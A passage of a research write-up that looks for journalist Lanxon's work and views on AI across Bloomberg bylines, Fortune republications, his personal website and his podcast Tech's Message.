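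His name is also missing from two of Bloomberg's main stories about OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman that month. Bass and Metz, who had both worked on the AI glossary, were among the reporters on *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023). *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023), published three weeks after the firing, has the collective byline "Bloomberg News" and credits Shirin Ghaffary and Sarah McBride for assistance. Lanxon could have worked on that story, since a collective byline can cover any number of people.

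Fortune lists four Bloomberg stories with Lanxon's byline, from 2019 to 2021, and none is about AI. Fortune was still republishing Bloomberg's AI news in late 2023, including the summit report and the first of the OpenAI stories. If Lanxon had been writing many of the big AI stories, one or two would probably have appeared there, so their absence is consistent with him mostly editing other people's work.

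Lanxon gives no opinion about AI on his personal website. He describes himself there as "primarily a consumer technology and business journalist", which may help explain why his metaverse explainer covers products and profits much better than social consequences.

The website also mentions Technically Speaking, a QuickTake show that he writes and hosts, but a search found no episodes.

Tech's Message, the podcast he founded, produces and hosts with Ian Morris, is a more promising place to look for his opinions. The hosts can say what they think of a product or a prediction, which a Bloomberg news report wouldn't normally allow. Remarks from 2025 or 2026 about whether AI is dangerous or overrated would be the most useful, because AI systems were far stronger by then.

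Automated podcast indexes sometimes confuse Lanxon with "NLW", the name used by Nathaniel Whittemore, who hosts The AI Daily Brief and comments on AI most days. Readers looking for Lanxon's remarks on AI should therefore check who is speaking.
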